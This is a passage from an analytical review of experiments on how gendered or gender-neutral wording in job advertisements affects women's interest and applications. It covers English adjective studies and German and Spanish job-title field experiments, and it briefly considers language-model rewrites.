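The experiment with 43 students tested only the first step, their estimates of how many women worked in a job. Gaucher and colleagues then used the same six advertisements to test whether 63 female and 33 male students felt they would belong in the jobs and found them appealing. The jobs were plumber, engineer, nurse, administrative assistant, estate agent and retail sales manager. Each student again read three advertisements in a masculine version and three in a feminine version. In the masculine version, the nurse's employer was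 "determined to deliver superior medical treatment". In the feminine version, it was "committed" to care that was "sympathetic" to patients' needs.

The students rated each job's appeal, and how well they would fit in, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Masculine wording | Feminine wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal, women | 4.16 | 4.50 | +0.34 |
| Appeal, men | 4.61 | 4.22 | −0.39 |
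| Belonging, women | 3.98 | 4.31 | +0.33 |
| Belonging, men | 4.23 | 3.99 | −0.24 |

Only the women's differences were statistically significant. Gaucher and colleagues concluded that wording mainly affects women and that men had only a slight preference for the masculine versions. But the men's ratings of appeal changed more than the women's. The sample had about half as many men as women, so a difference of the same size was harder to distinguish from chance among the men. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that men don't respond to wording.

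A repeat with 73 people, about half of them men, supports the original conclusion better. Women again found the jobs less appealing when the wording was masculine (3.89 against 4.31), while men's ratings did not differ reliably.

The women seemed to prefer feminine wording regardless of the job, about as much in the plumber's advertisement as in the nurse's. But the experiment had two advertisements for each type of job, so it could have detected only a large difference between job types.

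In the last experiment, 118 women each read only one advertisement for an estate agent, so they could not compare the two styles. The average appeal was 3.86 with masculine wording and 4.34 with feminine wording. This is a moderate effect, meaning that a randomly chosen woman who read the feminine version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen woman who read the masculine version about 62% of the time. The women who read the masculine version also estimated the share of women in the company and the position to be about ten percentage points lower.

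None of these experiments included a neutral version. The feminine advertisements used feminine words (6.9% of the text) nearly as often as the masculine ones used masculine words, so the women may have disliked the masculine words, liked the feminine ones, or both. Neutral rewriting removes masculine words without adding feminine ones, so if the women were mostly responding to feminine words like "committed" and "sympathetic", a neutral version might have appealed to them no more than the masculine one did.

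### Belonging or doubts about skill?

Masculine wording could put women off because they think they wouldn't fit in or couldn't do the job. The estate agent experiment measured both. Women rated their ability to do the job at 4.89 on average with masculine wording and 4.99 with feminine wording, which is not a reliable difference. Their sense of belonging differed more, at 3.71 and 4.09. In the repeat with 73 people, wording also didn't change how much skill or training participants thought the jobs required.

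Gaucher and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. Masculine wording lowered appeal by 0.21 on a standardised scale. After controlling for belonging and skill, the reduction was 0.09. Belonging seems to account for more than half of the effect, and skill for almost none. The estimate for belonging is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.24.

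This analysis can't establish that a lower sense of belonging made the job less appealing. The researchers changed only the wording, not the sense of belonging, and the women answered both sets of questions in the same sitting. A woman may imagine fitting in because the job already appeals to her. The questions also overlap, since "I could fit in well at this company" is close in meaning to "This company seems like a great place to work". The finding on skill avoids this problem because it directly compares two randomly assigned groups, but a sample of 118 could have missed a modest difference.

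Doubts about qualifications may still keep women from applying, even if gendered wording doesn't cause those doubts. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (2022) describes an experiment that varied how an advertisement phrased its requirements, with one version using stereotypically masculine words. Across the versions, men were more willing to apply than similarly qualified women, but only among people who met fewer of the requirements. Men applied when they met 52.1% of the qualifications and women when they met 55.7%. The less qualified men were more confident that they met the requirements overall, and this explained the gap.

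It is also uncertain whether people care how many men or women they would work with. In *Breaking Gender Barriers*, Delfino (2022) varied the recruitment messages of a British programme for social workers so that potential applicants formed different impressions of the share of men in the job. This had no effect on how many men applied, though women considering a male-dominated job may well react differently.

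### Replacing masculine words with neutral ones

*Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity* (He and Kang, 2025) tested a change much closer to a neutral rewrite. Their summary of the paper for managers, *A fair hiring hack*, describes a pilot survey and three further studies.

In the pilot, 793 people gave their reactions to examples of masculine wording. Women said it made them less likely to apply, and almost a third of the men also reacted negatively. Some of these men expected colleagues to judge them for not being masculine enough. But the survey drew respondents' attention to the wording, whereas the students in Gaucher and colleagues' research never mentioned it.

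The first study was observational and covered 32,834 applicants, 39.8% of them women, to 576 advertisements from a large Canadian company between September 2015 and January 2017. UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*, which describes an earlier version of the research, reports that women made up 41% of applicants to advertisements with less masculine wording than average and 34% of applicants to those with more.

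We can't infer from that gap of seven points what would happen if the company edited an advertisement, because one with many masculine words may be for a job that fewer women want. The researchers were more interested in differences among men. They scored each first name by the share of people with that name who are men, and found that men with more typically male names were more likely to apply for jobs with masculine advertisements. The pattern also held within male-dominated jobs. However, names are a crude measure because they also reflect age and family background.

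For the second study, a Canadian investment firm let the researchers edit a real advertisement for an entry-level job. The firm advertised the job about once a month and had mostly attracted men. The researchers replaced a "passion" for capital markets with an "interest in capital markets", and "entrepreneurial spirit" with a "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas". Masculine words fell from 1.52% of the text to 0.6%, while feminine words rose from 0.61% to 0.89%. A tool that compares the two counts would have changed the advertisement's label from masculine to feminine, but readers found the new version less masculine and no more feminine.

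The share of women among applicants rose by about 4% straight away, and the increase lasted for the remaining ten months of the study. It isn't clear whether this means four percentage points or 4% of the original share. The data cover 3,503 applicants over 32 months, or about 110 a month, and 19.3% of them had names that the researchers classified as female. An increase of four percentage points would be about four extra women a month, while a 4% relative increase would be less than one.

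The researchers compared one vacancy before and after January 2019 and could not randomise which applicants saw which version. Another change that month, such as the firm recruiting at more universities, could have produced the same result. Applications from men also rose, mostly from men with less typically male names. That fits with neutral wording appealing to more people, but a new recruitment drive could also bring in more applicants of both genders.

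Besides removing gendered associations, the edit may also have made the employer seem to ask for less, which could have attracted some of the extra applicants. The firm's human resources staff checked that the substance of the advertisement stayed the same, but an interest in capital markets is a weaker requirement than a passion for them.

The third study did randomise the wording. It showed 790 people either the old or the new version, with an invented company name, and the analysis concentrated on those with experience in male-dominated industries. The new version made the ideal candidate seem less masculine. How people responded to it depended on how important being a man or a woman was to their sense of who they were:

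- Women who identified strongly with their gender found the neutral version more appealing and said they were more likely to apply.
- Women who identified weakly showed no difference.
- Men who identified weakly found the neutral version more appealing.
- Men who identified strongly showed no difference.

The edit therefore doesn't seem to have attracted female applicants by putting off men. It is less certain which women responded. The earlier version of the research, with nearly 700 participants, reported that neutral wording made women more likely to apply whether they identified strongly or weakly. Results for subgroups often change in this way between samples or analyses, so an employer shouldn't rely on the differences between groups of women.

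In *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, a commentary on He and Kang's paper, Cheryan and Muragishi (2025) consider the test on a live advertisement a major strength, because laboratory effects don't always appear in more complicated settings. They also warn that if an employer changes its advertisements but keeps a highly masculine culture, some employees may see the new wording as hypocritical. But neutral advertisements could also bring in people who gradually change the culture. He and Kang's studies end with the application, so they can't show which happens.

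### Two studies that found almost nothing

Castilla and Rho (2023) had much more data on job seekers' behaviour. In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, they analysed 296,000 American job postings from an online recruitment platform over two years. About 487,000 job seekers had viewed the postings and sent recruiters more than 590,000 enquiries, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. The researchers inferred job seekers' gender from their first names and used word embeddings to score how feminine or masculine each posting's language was.

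MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women* reports that when a posting's femininity score was one standard deviation higher, the probability that a woman, compared with a man, would enquire about the job was 0.3% higher. If the relationship is linear, moving a posting from two standard deviations more masculine than average to two more feminine would raise this probability by only 1.2%. The relationship was statistically significant, but with this much data even a trivial difference can be.

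This part of the research was observational, so it can't rule out a hidden effect. For example, employers who struggle to attract women might deliberately use feminine wording, which would make such wording look less effective than it is. The researchers controlled for other factors, but they couldn't control for every difference between vacancies. Still, the data covered more than half a million enquiries and showed little effect, which is evidence against ordinary differences in wording having a large one.

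Castilla and Rho followed this with an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 2,500 job seekers completed a survey, and about 1,500 of them then clicked a link to learn about a part-time job as a research project assistant. The researchers randomly showed each person who clicked one of three versions of the advertisement. The feminine version included "supportive", "interpersonal" and "sensitive", the masculine one included "assertive", "analytical" and "outspoken", and the neutral one had no strongly gendered words.

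Castilla and Rho also varied the recruiter, who was named Jennifer, named John or left unnamed. Overall, women showed more interest in the job than men did. Neither the wording nor the recruiter had a statistically significant effect on women's probability of applying, a result that Castilla and Rho call unexpected.

This experiment tested neutral wording more fairly than Gaucher and colleagues' experiments, because it included all three versions. But it could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter to an employer. If half of the 1,500 people were women, about 250 women saw each version. By the usual statistical standards, their application rates would have had to differ by roughly 10 to 13 percentage points for the experiment to detect the difference reliably.

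If women's share of applicants at the investment firm rose from 19% to 23% while the number of men stayed the same, about a quarter more women must have applied. In an experiment where 20% of women apply, the same increase would bring the rate to 25%. That five-point difference is half the smallest difference Castilla and Rho's experiment could reliably detect, so its null result doesn't contradict He and Kang.

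The job and the participants may also have made an effect less likely. Research assistant is not an obviously male job, and everyone in the experiment had already clicked to find out more. People whom the wording might have discouraged could have been among the 1,000 who never clicked and so never saw any of the three versions.

For the average vacancy, the platform data support Castilla and Rho's conclusion that wording hardly matters in practice. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for advertisements with unusually masculine wording in fields that women already expect to be male-dominated.

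### Removing requirements as well as adjectives

An employer can also shorten the list of qualifications, since women may be more reluctant than men to apply when they don't meet all of them. Abraham and colleagues (2024) tested this in an experiment at Uber. They randomly showed 60,000 people either the original advertisements for more than 600 corporate jobs or new versions that left out optional and superfluous qualifications.

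*Job Credentials In the Labor Market*, a registration of an experiment with the same design, describes the edits in more detail. The researchers deleted optional credentials such as "PhD preferred", removed adjectives such as "excellent" before "coding skills", and rephrased vague requirements. They assigned people to a version by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so someone who looked at a job both at home and at work could have seen both versions. This would make any effect look slightly smaller.

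Applications rose by 7%, with similar increases for women and men, so the pool grew but did not become more balanced. If 100 people had applied for a job before, 30 of them women, about 107 would apply afterwards, 32 of them women, and women's share would still be 30%. An employer who looked only at the number of female applicants could wrongly conclude that the balance had improved.

The shorter advertisements attracted women with lower skills, but some highly skilled women no longer applied. The additional men had all levels of skill, including the highest. The published abstract doesn't explain why some highly skilled women stopped applying. Perhaps they had seen the optional credentials as a chance to stand out, and the shorter list made the job seem less suited to them.

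These results don't isolate gendered wording, because the edits changed the stated requirements along with the adjectives. But they are relevant to a language model that turns "excellent analytical skills" into something vaguer. The employer could lose some of its best female candidates through such an edit, even if the share of women among applicants stayed the same.

### Inclusive language and the British workforce

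The British study of 28.6 million advertisements is the largest, but it has no data on applicants. Besides trait words, Hu and colleagues estimated the effects of five other kinds of language on the workforce. The table shows the estimated change in women's share of the workforce, in percentage points, for a one-point move towards the feminine or inclusive end of each 100-point scale.

| Kind of language | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
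|---|---|---|
| "She" and similar words, rather than "he" | −0.07 | −0.14 to −0.01 |
| Feminine trait words | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |
| Feminine descriptions of the work | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Family-friendly conditions | +0.31 | 0.04 to 0.59 |
| Formal equality pledges | +0.10 | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| Inclusive workplace culture | +0.07 | 0.01 to 0.14 |

The estimate for formal pledges was not quite statistically significant. Neither pledges nor descriptions of an inclusive culture had a detectable effect on the share of workers from racial minorities.

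The study did not measure whether advertisements attracted women or deterred them from applying, so the table does not support advising employers to mention parental leave and avoid "caring". UMass Amherst's news article *In Study of DEI Language in Job Ads* comes close to giving that advice when it describes family-friendly postings as attracting women and feminine descriptions as deterring them from applying. Many people in the workforce figures would have been hired years before their employer wrote the advertisements.

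Another problem with treating the six estimates as separate findings is that the data are observational, and the doubt about using an advertisement's length to isolate the effect of trait words applies to all six. If longer advertisements are more common in occupations with more women, for reasons unrelated to wording, the method would estimate a positive effect for any kind of language that is more common in longer advertisements and a negative effect for any kind that is less common in them.

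The six p-values are similar, ranging from 0.026 to 0.052. We would expect this if the table mostly showed one relationship, between length and the share of women, on six different scales. The agreement between the estimates adds little support for them, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

The result for family-friendly language is also plausible because such language describes the job. WorkLife also reports surveys of final-year students by economists at the University of Pittsburgh, in which women were willing to give up an average of 7.3% of their salary for more flexible working arrangements, and men 1.1%. An employer that offers flexible hours should say so in its advertisements, but family-friendly wording can't bring the same benefit to one that doesn't. Monideepa Tarafdar, who co-wrote the British study, similarly advises employers to describe what they actually do to be inclusive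 and to avoid standard statements.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is how strongly gendered the wording is. At the rates in Gaucher and colleagues' experiments, a 300-word advertisement would contain about 25 masculine words in the masculine version and almost none in the feminine version. The edit at the investment firm would remove fewer than three from an advertisement of that length. The stronger contrast in the laboratory is easier to detect, but few employers write such strongly gendered advertisements.

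The size of the wording change can't explain all the results, because He and Kang reported an effect from a slight edit. That edit may have removed particularly noticeable phrases. Applicants may learn more about an employer from "passion for capital markets" than from "analytical", even though each adds only one or two words to a count of gendered words. Alternatively, something besides the wording may have changed at the firm, which a before-and-after comparison can't rule out.

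The studies also measured different outcomes, and a moderate effect on appeal can go with a tiny effect on applications. In the estate agent experiment, the correlation between wording and appeal was about 0.21. Suppose the correlation between finding a job appealing and applying for it is 0.3 (an invented figure). If wording affects applications only through appeal, its correlation with applying is 0.21 × 0.3, or about 0.06. If about half of the women apply, the share applying would differ by about six percentage points between the two versions of the advertisement.

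The gap in masculine words between those versions was about nine times as large as the gap between the two versions of the investment firm's advertisement. If the effect is proportional to the number of words, an ordinary edit would change the application rate by less than one percentage point. By this rough calculation, the laboratory results and the platform data could both be right, but an increase of four percentage points at the investment firm looks surprisingly large.

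The effect of wording may also depend on the occupation, because wording can more easily change someone's impression of a workplace if they don't already have a firm one. A woman who knows that most plumbers are men learns little from the word "competitive", whereas a graduate considering an unfamiliar job in finance may take it as a clue. Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, found a similar pattern for German job titles. The English-language evidence is too limited to confirm it. Gaucher and colleagues found no difference between types of job, and the other two experiments on gendered wording each used a single vacancy, so they could not compare occupations.

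On a real job site, readers have much stronger cues than adjectives. Marinescu and Wolthoff, in *Opening the Black Box of the Matching Function*, studied vacancies on CareerBuilder, an American job site. Job titles alone explained more than 80% of the variation between vacancies in applicants' education and experience, and more than 90% of the variation in pay among vacancies that stated a wage. These figures don't concern gender, but they suggest that applicants do much of their sorting by job title before they read the description.

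Job seekers can also look up an employer's reputation, and Emilio Castilla argues that a company's perceived culture may deter women however its advertisements are worded. In the laboratory, the students had only a generic text of 70 to 115 words, so each word had more influence than it would on a job site. The investment firm's vacancy avoids part of this problem because the employer and the job stayed the same when the wording changed. On the recruitment platform, the employer, job and wording all varied from one posting to the next.

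### Advertisements neutralised by a language model

People wrote or edited every version of the advertisements in these experiments, so none of the experiments tested a language model's rewrites. A company may have tested such rewrites on its own applicants without publishing the results, but little evidence supports the public claims about them. In WorkLife's article, for example, a Phenom executive recommends ChatGPT for making job descriptions more inclusive, but the article doesn't compare applicants before and after a rewrite. Its most impressive figure, from the software company Datapeople, is that remote jobs receive 4.5 times as many female candidates on average. That figure measures the effect of a job's location rather than its advertisement's wording.

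Wiles and Horton didn't ask for neutral wording in their experiment, and the Australian user research with ChatGPT didn't record applications, so each study covered only part of the question.

Applicants see only the finished text, so they should respond to a model's edit much as they would to the same edit by a person. But a model may make different edits. He and Kang chose a few replacements and had the firm's staff check them. A model asked for a neutral version might add warm phrases about the team, remove a requirement or lengthen the text, and any of these changes could attract or discourage applicants regardless of any change to masculine words.

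## Do applicants respond to gender-neutral job titles in German and Spanish?

Gender-neutral wording has drawn more women to some German and Spanish advertisements, but both large field experiments found an average effect close to zero. It drew more women in the Spanish experiment only when few similar advertisements used it, and in the German experiment in one of three fields. Both research teams think women treat such wording as a clue about the employer. If so, the benefit could disappear once writing software produces it for everyone.

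### Ways around the generic masculine

Most German and Spanish nouns for people have a masculine and a feminine form. German adds "-in" to the masculine noun, so "Lehrer" (teacher) becomes "Lehrerin" for a woman. Spanish changes the ending, as in "ingeniero" and "ingeniera" (engineer). A few Spanish nouns, such as "analista" (analyst), have only one form, but the article still shows a gender ("un analista" or "una analista"). Employers have traditionally used the masculine for a candidate they don't yet know.

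Del Carpio and Fujiwara took the rules for their Spanish experiment from a guide by Peru's Ministry of Women and Vulnerable Populations. Editors first try to avoid the masculine noun, for example with an imperative, the pronoun "quien" (whoever) or the noun "persona". If that fails, they name both genders with the feminine first, as in "una ingeniera o un ingeniero". An adjective that stands alone gets a slash, as in "titulada/o" (graduate). The rules leave out newer forms such as "amigues", which some speakers prefer because they also include non-binary people.

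German writers can also use a neutral noun or pair the feminine and masculine forms ("Entwicklerinnen und Entwickler"). Many now combine the two forms in one word, with a colon, asterisk or underscore before the feminine ending. Gorny and colleagues chose the colon for their experiment because it works with screen readers.

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Los candidatos que cumplan con los requisitos deberán enviar su CV | Envíe su CV si cumple con los requisitos |
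| German | Wir suchen einen erfahrenen Entwickler, der gern im Team arbeitet. | Wir suchen eine:n erfahrene:n Entwickler:in, die:der gern im Team arbeitet. |

The Spanish line comes from Del Carpio and Fujiwara's rules and changes "candidates who meet the requirements must send their CV" to "send your CV if you meet the requirements". The German line is an invented request for an experienced developer who likes working in a team.

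### What a writing model has to get right

The German edit changes four words because the article, adjective and pronoun must agree with the noun. A program that replaced only the job title would write "einen erfahrenen Entwickler:in", which is ungrammatical and leaves the article and adjective masculine. A neutral noun such as "Fachkraft" (skilled worker) avoids the colons, but it is less specific than "developer", and someone searching for "Entwickler" might not find the vacancy.

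People make agreement mistakes too. One sample answer in the Spanish rules replaces "los candidatos" with the neutral "quienes" but ends with "serán entrevistados" (will be interviewed), which is still masculine. "Entrevistaremos a quienes pasen el primer filtro" (we will interview those who pass the first stage) would solve this. Another sample answer changes "un Ingeniero Civil" to "Profesionales en Ingeniería", which includes women but omits the specialty, civil engineering.

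A model also has to leave some masculine words alone. "El equipo" (the team) is masculine whatever the gender of its members. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a set of tests for Italian, requires models to find only the expressions whose gender is linked to a person, rewrite them, and produce gender-fair Italian when translating from English.

Recent evaluations suggest that models need explicit instructions and that their drafts need checking. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) found that models consistently used masculine generics when answering ordinary requests, whether or not the request contained one. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) tested how a German model refers back to a person it has already mentioned. The model was much more likely to use masculine words whatever form came before, although gender-inclusive forms made feminine and neutral words more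 likely. A draft could therefore begin with "Entwickler:in" and call the same person "er" (he) two sentences later.

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) evaluated instructions written separately for each language. The German instructions tell the model to use neutral nouns with endings such as "-kraft" or "-personal" where possible and the asterisk otherwise, and to avoid gendered pronouns for people in general. Results differed between languages, and the human evaluation found a very large increase in misgendering in Russian. This study isn't specifically about job advertisements, so it shows which errors to look for in them but not how often those errors would occur.

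### The Spanish experiment

Del Carpio and Fujiwara worked with Get on Board, a job site for the technology sector in Latin America. Employers submitted 2,535 advertisements between April and November 2020, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to either the usual checks or the same checks plus gender-neutral editing. The site's staff did the editing, and applicants didn't know about the experiment. The main analysis covers the 2,201 advertisements that the researchers could compare with similar ones posted at about the same time.

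On average, editing changed women's share of applicants by −0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.69 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to +1.3 points, so a large average benefit is very unlikely.

The researchers then looked at what else applicants would have seen. The site lists search results roughly by date, so they defined an advertisement's neighbours as those with similar job titles posted up to three days before or after it. They calculated the share of these neighbours that were in the edited group, which would be 43% for three out of seven. This share was also random, because it depended on the same random assignment.

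| Share of neighbours in the edited group | Effect on women's share of applicants (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| up to 34% | +3.7 | 1.5 |
| 34% to 63% | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| over 63% | −0.9 | 1.3 |

Women made up 14.6% of applicants to the average unedited advertisement, so the rise in the first row is about a quarter of that share. Its p-value is 0.035 in a test that allows for advertisements affecting one another. The other two estimates are not statistically significant.

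A p-value of 0.035 in one of three groups is normally weak evidence, but two further checks support the pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers defined neighbours as similar advertisements posted one or two months later, which applicants couldn't have seen. It also faded as they widened the window beyond a week. Still, the effect doesn't decline steadily, since the middle group has the lowest estimate. A single experiment also can't establish a threshold at 34%.

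Neutral wording may have a larger effect than these figures show, because many unedited advertisements were already neutral. About half the titles were in English, and 43.5% of the unedited advertisements had no gendered words in the title, job description or requirements. Editing raised this to more than 85%. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that making these sections fully neutral raised women's share by nearly nine points where neighbours were mostly unedited. The estimate is very uncertain, and 1.5 points would also be consistent with the data.

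The increase seems to have come mainly from more women applying. Their average quality did not fall on the site's own score. Among candidates whom employers kept after the first screening, women's share rose by 4.3 percentage points where few neighbours were in the edited group. Too few employers recorded their hires to show whether more women got jobs.

### What women inferred from the wording

To find out why wording might matter, Del Carpio and Fujiwara surveyed 546 graduates of Laboratoria, a non-profit organisation that trains Latin American women for technology jobs. Each woman read two invented advertisements, one masculine and one neutral, in random order, and rated each from 0 to 10 on several questions. She knew that her answers would influence the job recommendations she received later. The researchers didn't mention the wording.

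Overall, neutral wording raised the rating for an inclusive culture by 1.27 points and the stated likelihood of applying by 0.50. It also led the women to think that the company employed more women. The researchers added a statement about diversity to half the advertisements at random. This statement raised the culture rating by 0.98 points but the likelihood of applying by only 0.01.

The order in which women read the advertisements made a large difference to the effect of neutral wording. This table shows the effect in the first advertisement each woman read, when she had nothing to compare it with, and in the second.

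| Question | First advertisement | Second advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| The company has an inclusive culture | +0.49 | +2.07 |
| The company is looking for someone like me | +0.64 | +0.80 |
| The job offers a good work-life balance | −0.03 | +1.01 |
| I would apply | −0.27 | +1.28 |
| I meet the requirements | +0.03 | +0.30 |

When the women had no other ad for comparison, neutral wording changed what they believed about the company but did not make them more willing to apply (their willingness fell by 0.27, which is within the range of chance). They became more willing only when they could see that another employer had worded its ad differently. This fits the field experiment, where neutral wording helped when most neighbouring ads were unedited.

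But the second advertisement may also have revealed the purpose of the survey. A woman who noticed the change from "desarrollador" to "desarrollador/a" could have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear and said it out of politeness. Del Carpio and Fujiwara think this unlikely, because the same politeness should have raised the ratings for diversity statements. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because every respondent saw the wording change, while only about half saw a diversity statement appear or disappear.

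### The German experiment

Gorny and colleagues worked with Workwise, a German job platform, from September 2021 to November 2022. They changed only the job title, for example from "Entwickler" to "Entwickler:in", and assigned titles at random. The new titles appeared in copies of the advertisements on partner websites, which bring in about 60% of the platform's traffic, so some applicants probably never saw them.

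Across all 1,898 advertisements, the new titles had no statistically significant effect on applications from women or on applications overall. The researchers had planned from the start to estimate the effect separately for three fields. The table shows the estimated change in women's applications per advertisement, before and after adjusting for differences between companies, application procedures and texts.

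| Field | Women in the workforce | Change, unadjusted | Change, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and development | 16.3% | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Business and management | 43.9% | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Marketing and sales | 54.0% | −2.1 | −0.9 |

Business and management advertisements with masculine titles received an average of 4.9 applications from women. Gorny and colleagues divide the adjusted increase of 2.4 by this figure to get their main result, a rise of about 50%.

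That figure is probably too high. It comes from a Tobit regression, a method for data with many zeros, which treats a count of zero as a hidden value that may be negative. The coefficient of 2.4 measures the change on this hidden scale. We can roughly convert it to actual applications by multiplying it by the share of advertisements that received at least one application from a woman, about 71% across the whole study. This gives 1.7 extra applications, or about 35%.

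The estimate is also imprecise. On the researchers' scale, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no increase to nearly double. If the titles had no effect in any of the three fields, there would still be a 14% chance of at least one result this significant. Before adjustment, the fall in marketing and sales was as large as the rise in business and management, with similar statistical support. The researchers emphasise the rise, which is the more robust of the two, but a cautious reader would want to see it replicated.

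Women also clicked on the business and management advertisements about 40% more often, so any effect began before they read the full text. Because the clicks came from the same advertisements, they don't independently confirm an effect.

Gorny and colleagues found no reliable fall in men's applications in any field when job titles were gender-fair, and the platform's score for how well applicants fitted the job didn't fall either. The experiment gives little support to employers who avoid such titles for fear of losing male applicants.

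### Recruiters and eye movements

Gorny and colleagues asked 178 people with hiring experience in Germany, Austria and Switzerland how gender-fair job titles would affect applications. On average, they expected more women and fewer men to apply. The recruiters then designed an advertisement, knowing they could earn a bonus if a job seeker in a later study applied. About two thirds chose a gender-fair title. Those who expected it to attract applicants chose it more often, but support for gender equality was a stronger predictor. A recruiter one standard deviation more supportive than average was about 15 percentage points more likely to choose it.

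Applicants can learn something about an employer from a job title only if different employers choose different titles. The recruiters' answers suggest that employers do, but each recruiter's answers reflect one person's attitudes, and a recruiter who supports equality may work for a company that doesn't.

In the laboratory, 136 students chose from lists of 12 job titles while a camera tracked their eyes. Women clicked somewhat more often on gender-fair titles for jobs in business and management, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.064 in the most detailed analysis of individual choices). They didn't look at these titles for reliably longer. Gorny and colleagues conclude that the titles changed women's beliefs about the job rather than just catching their eye.

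The eye-tracking data only weakly support this. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest increase in looking time, and a reader can notice a colon at a glance. The absence of longer looks is also weak evidence about beliefs, which the researchers could have asked about directly.

### Clicks on 256,934 job listings

Hetjens and Hartmann (2024), in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, compared far more advertisements but did not assign the titles at random. They used data on 256,934 listings from 2020 to 2022 on StepStone, a German recruitment site. Women made up a higher share of the users who opened a listing when its title was gender-sensitive, according to *Gender-sensitive job titles may affect women's interest in job ads* (2024), a news summary of the study. The relationship was stronger for titles with the feminine ending "-in" than for neutral ones with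 "-kraft", and it held even in nursing, where most workers are women.

Employers who write "Entwickler:in" may differ in other ways, such as offering part-time work, and the jobs themselves may attract different people regardless of title. The study therefore can't show that changing a title would bring in more women. Hetjens and Hartmann (2025), in *Correction*, say where to find the full data and scripts, so other researchers could check whether the pattern holds when the same employer advertises the same job under different titles.

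### How a job title could work as a signal

Economists call a choice a signal when it reveals something that others can't observe directly. Applicants can't see an employer's culture, but they may reason that employers who welcome women are more likely to write "Entwickler:in". Gorny and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

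belief after a gender-fair title = αp ÷ (αp + β(1 − p))

Here p is the probability an applicant gives to the employer being inclusive before she reads the title. A share α of inclusive employers and a share β of other employers use gender-fair titles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 60%, β is 20%, and a woman considers a job only if she thinks the employer is at least 50% likely to be inclusive.

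| Belief before reading the title | After a masculine title | After a gender-fair title |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 14% |
| 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% | 96% |

The title changes her decision only in the middle row. In the first row, she expects a male-dominated workplace whichever title the ad uses, and in the last, she is already confident enough to apply. Gorny and colleagues think this is why gender-fair titles worked in business and management but not in the other two fields. They also found a borderline increase in women's applications for IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry, where expectations may be less fixed.

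The Spanish experiment, however, found its effect in technology, where only about one applicant in seven was a woman. The two results could still be consistent if women in Latin America had higher expectations of technology employers, or if editing the whole advertisement sent a stronger signal than changing the title. But neither field experiment measured what applicants believed beforehand, so it is too easy to explain any pattern by choosing suitable values of p.

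### Do masculine nouns bring men to mind?

Psychologists offer a different explanation, which is that masculine nouns bring men to mind and make women feel less included. Hetjens and Hartmann review several experiments that support this. In one, German and French readers who had seen a masculine plural were quicker to accept a follow-up sentence about "the men" than one about "the women". In another, with 591 primary school children, girls were less likely to feel able to do a job if the description used only the masculine form.

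If neutral wording attracted women mainly by making them think they met the requirements, it should help whatever the neighbouring advertisements look like, at least in the simplest version of the theory. In the Spanish field experiment, however, whether it helped depended on those advertisements. In the survey, neutral wording also affected women's view of the company much more than whether they thought they met the requirements. It may still have had a small effect on the latter. When Del Carpio and Fujiwara compared each woman's two answers, the rating for meeting the requirements rose by a statistically significant 0.18 points, compared with 1.30 for an inclusive culture.

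The StepStone data fit the psychological explanation better. A title with "-in" brings women to mind more directly than one with "-kraft", and applicants should learn little new from a gender-fair title in nursing. However, the comparison isn't randomised, and "-in" may also be a clearer signal because readers are more likely to notice it.

Contrast could also matter simply because people notice a form that differs from the one they have just read, even if they infer nothing about the employer. Del Carpio and Fujiwara acknowledge that their survey can't separate this from signalling. Signalling is still the best single explanation of the Spanish results.

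### What if every writing tool uses neutral titles?

If the signalling account is right, writing software could make gender-fair job titles uninformative. If a tool puts every title into a gender-fair form, α and β both become 100%, and the formula leaves the applicant's belief unchanged. A woman who thought an employer was 40% likely to be inclusive would still think so after reading the title. This is an inference from the model, since nobody has tested universal use. Even in the Spanish experiment, only 2.7% of the advertisements assigned to editing had neighbours that were all assigned to editing too.

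Gender-neutral titles could become a weaker signal of an employer's attitudes well before every employer uses such a tool. The recruiters' choice of title was informative because it partly reflected their attitudes, whereas a program's default reflects the developer's choice. Applicants who know that software writes most advertisements would have less reason to draw conclusions about the employer from the title. In the European Union, the legal duty to use neutral titles would weaken the signal further, because even reluctant employers have to comply.

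Applicants might then learn more from masculine titles than from gender-fair ones. Suppose 95% of inclusive employers use gender-fair titles and 50% of the others do. An applicant who initially sees a 40% chance that an employer is inclusive now raises that estimate only to 56% after a gender-fair title, but lowers it to 6% after a masculine one. Employers who changed nothing would look less inclusive than before. The Spanish data show no such penalty for unedited advertisements with many edited neighbours, although a small one could have gone undetected. Del Carpio and Fujiwara point out that the direction of this effect depends on applicants' earlier beliefs and the cost of applying.

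If the psychological explanation is right, the benefit should last even if every employer used neutral wording, because "Entwickler:in" would still bring women to mind. Over many years, neutral wording might also encourage more women to train for technology jobs, but an experiment lasting just over seven months is too short to show this.

Changing the wording of advertisements across a whole market can affect who applies when the old wording expressed a real preference. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite research on a Chinese job site that banned requests for male applicants. In advertisements that had made such requests, women's share of applicants rose by about five percentage points from 5.6%. But those employers had been telling women not to apply, whereas an employer who writes "ingeniero" may only be following the usual grammar.

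### Why English adjectives are different

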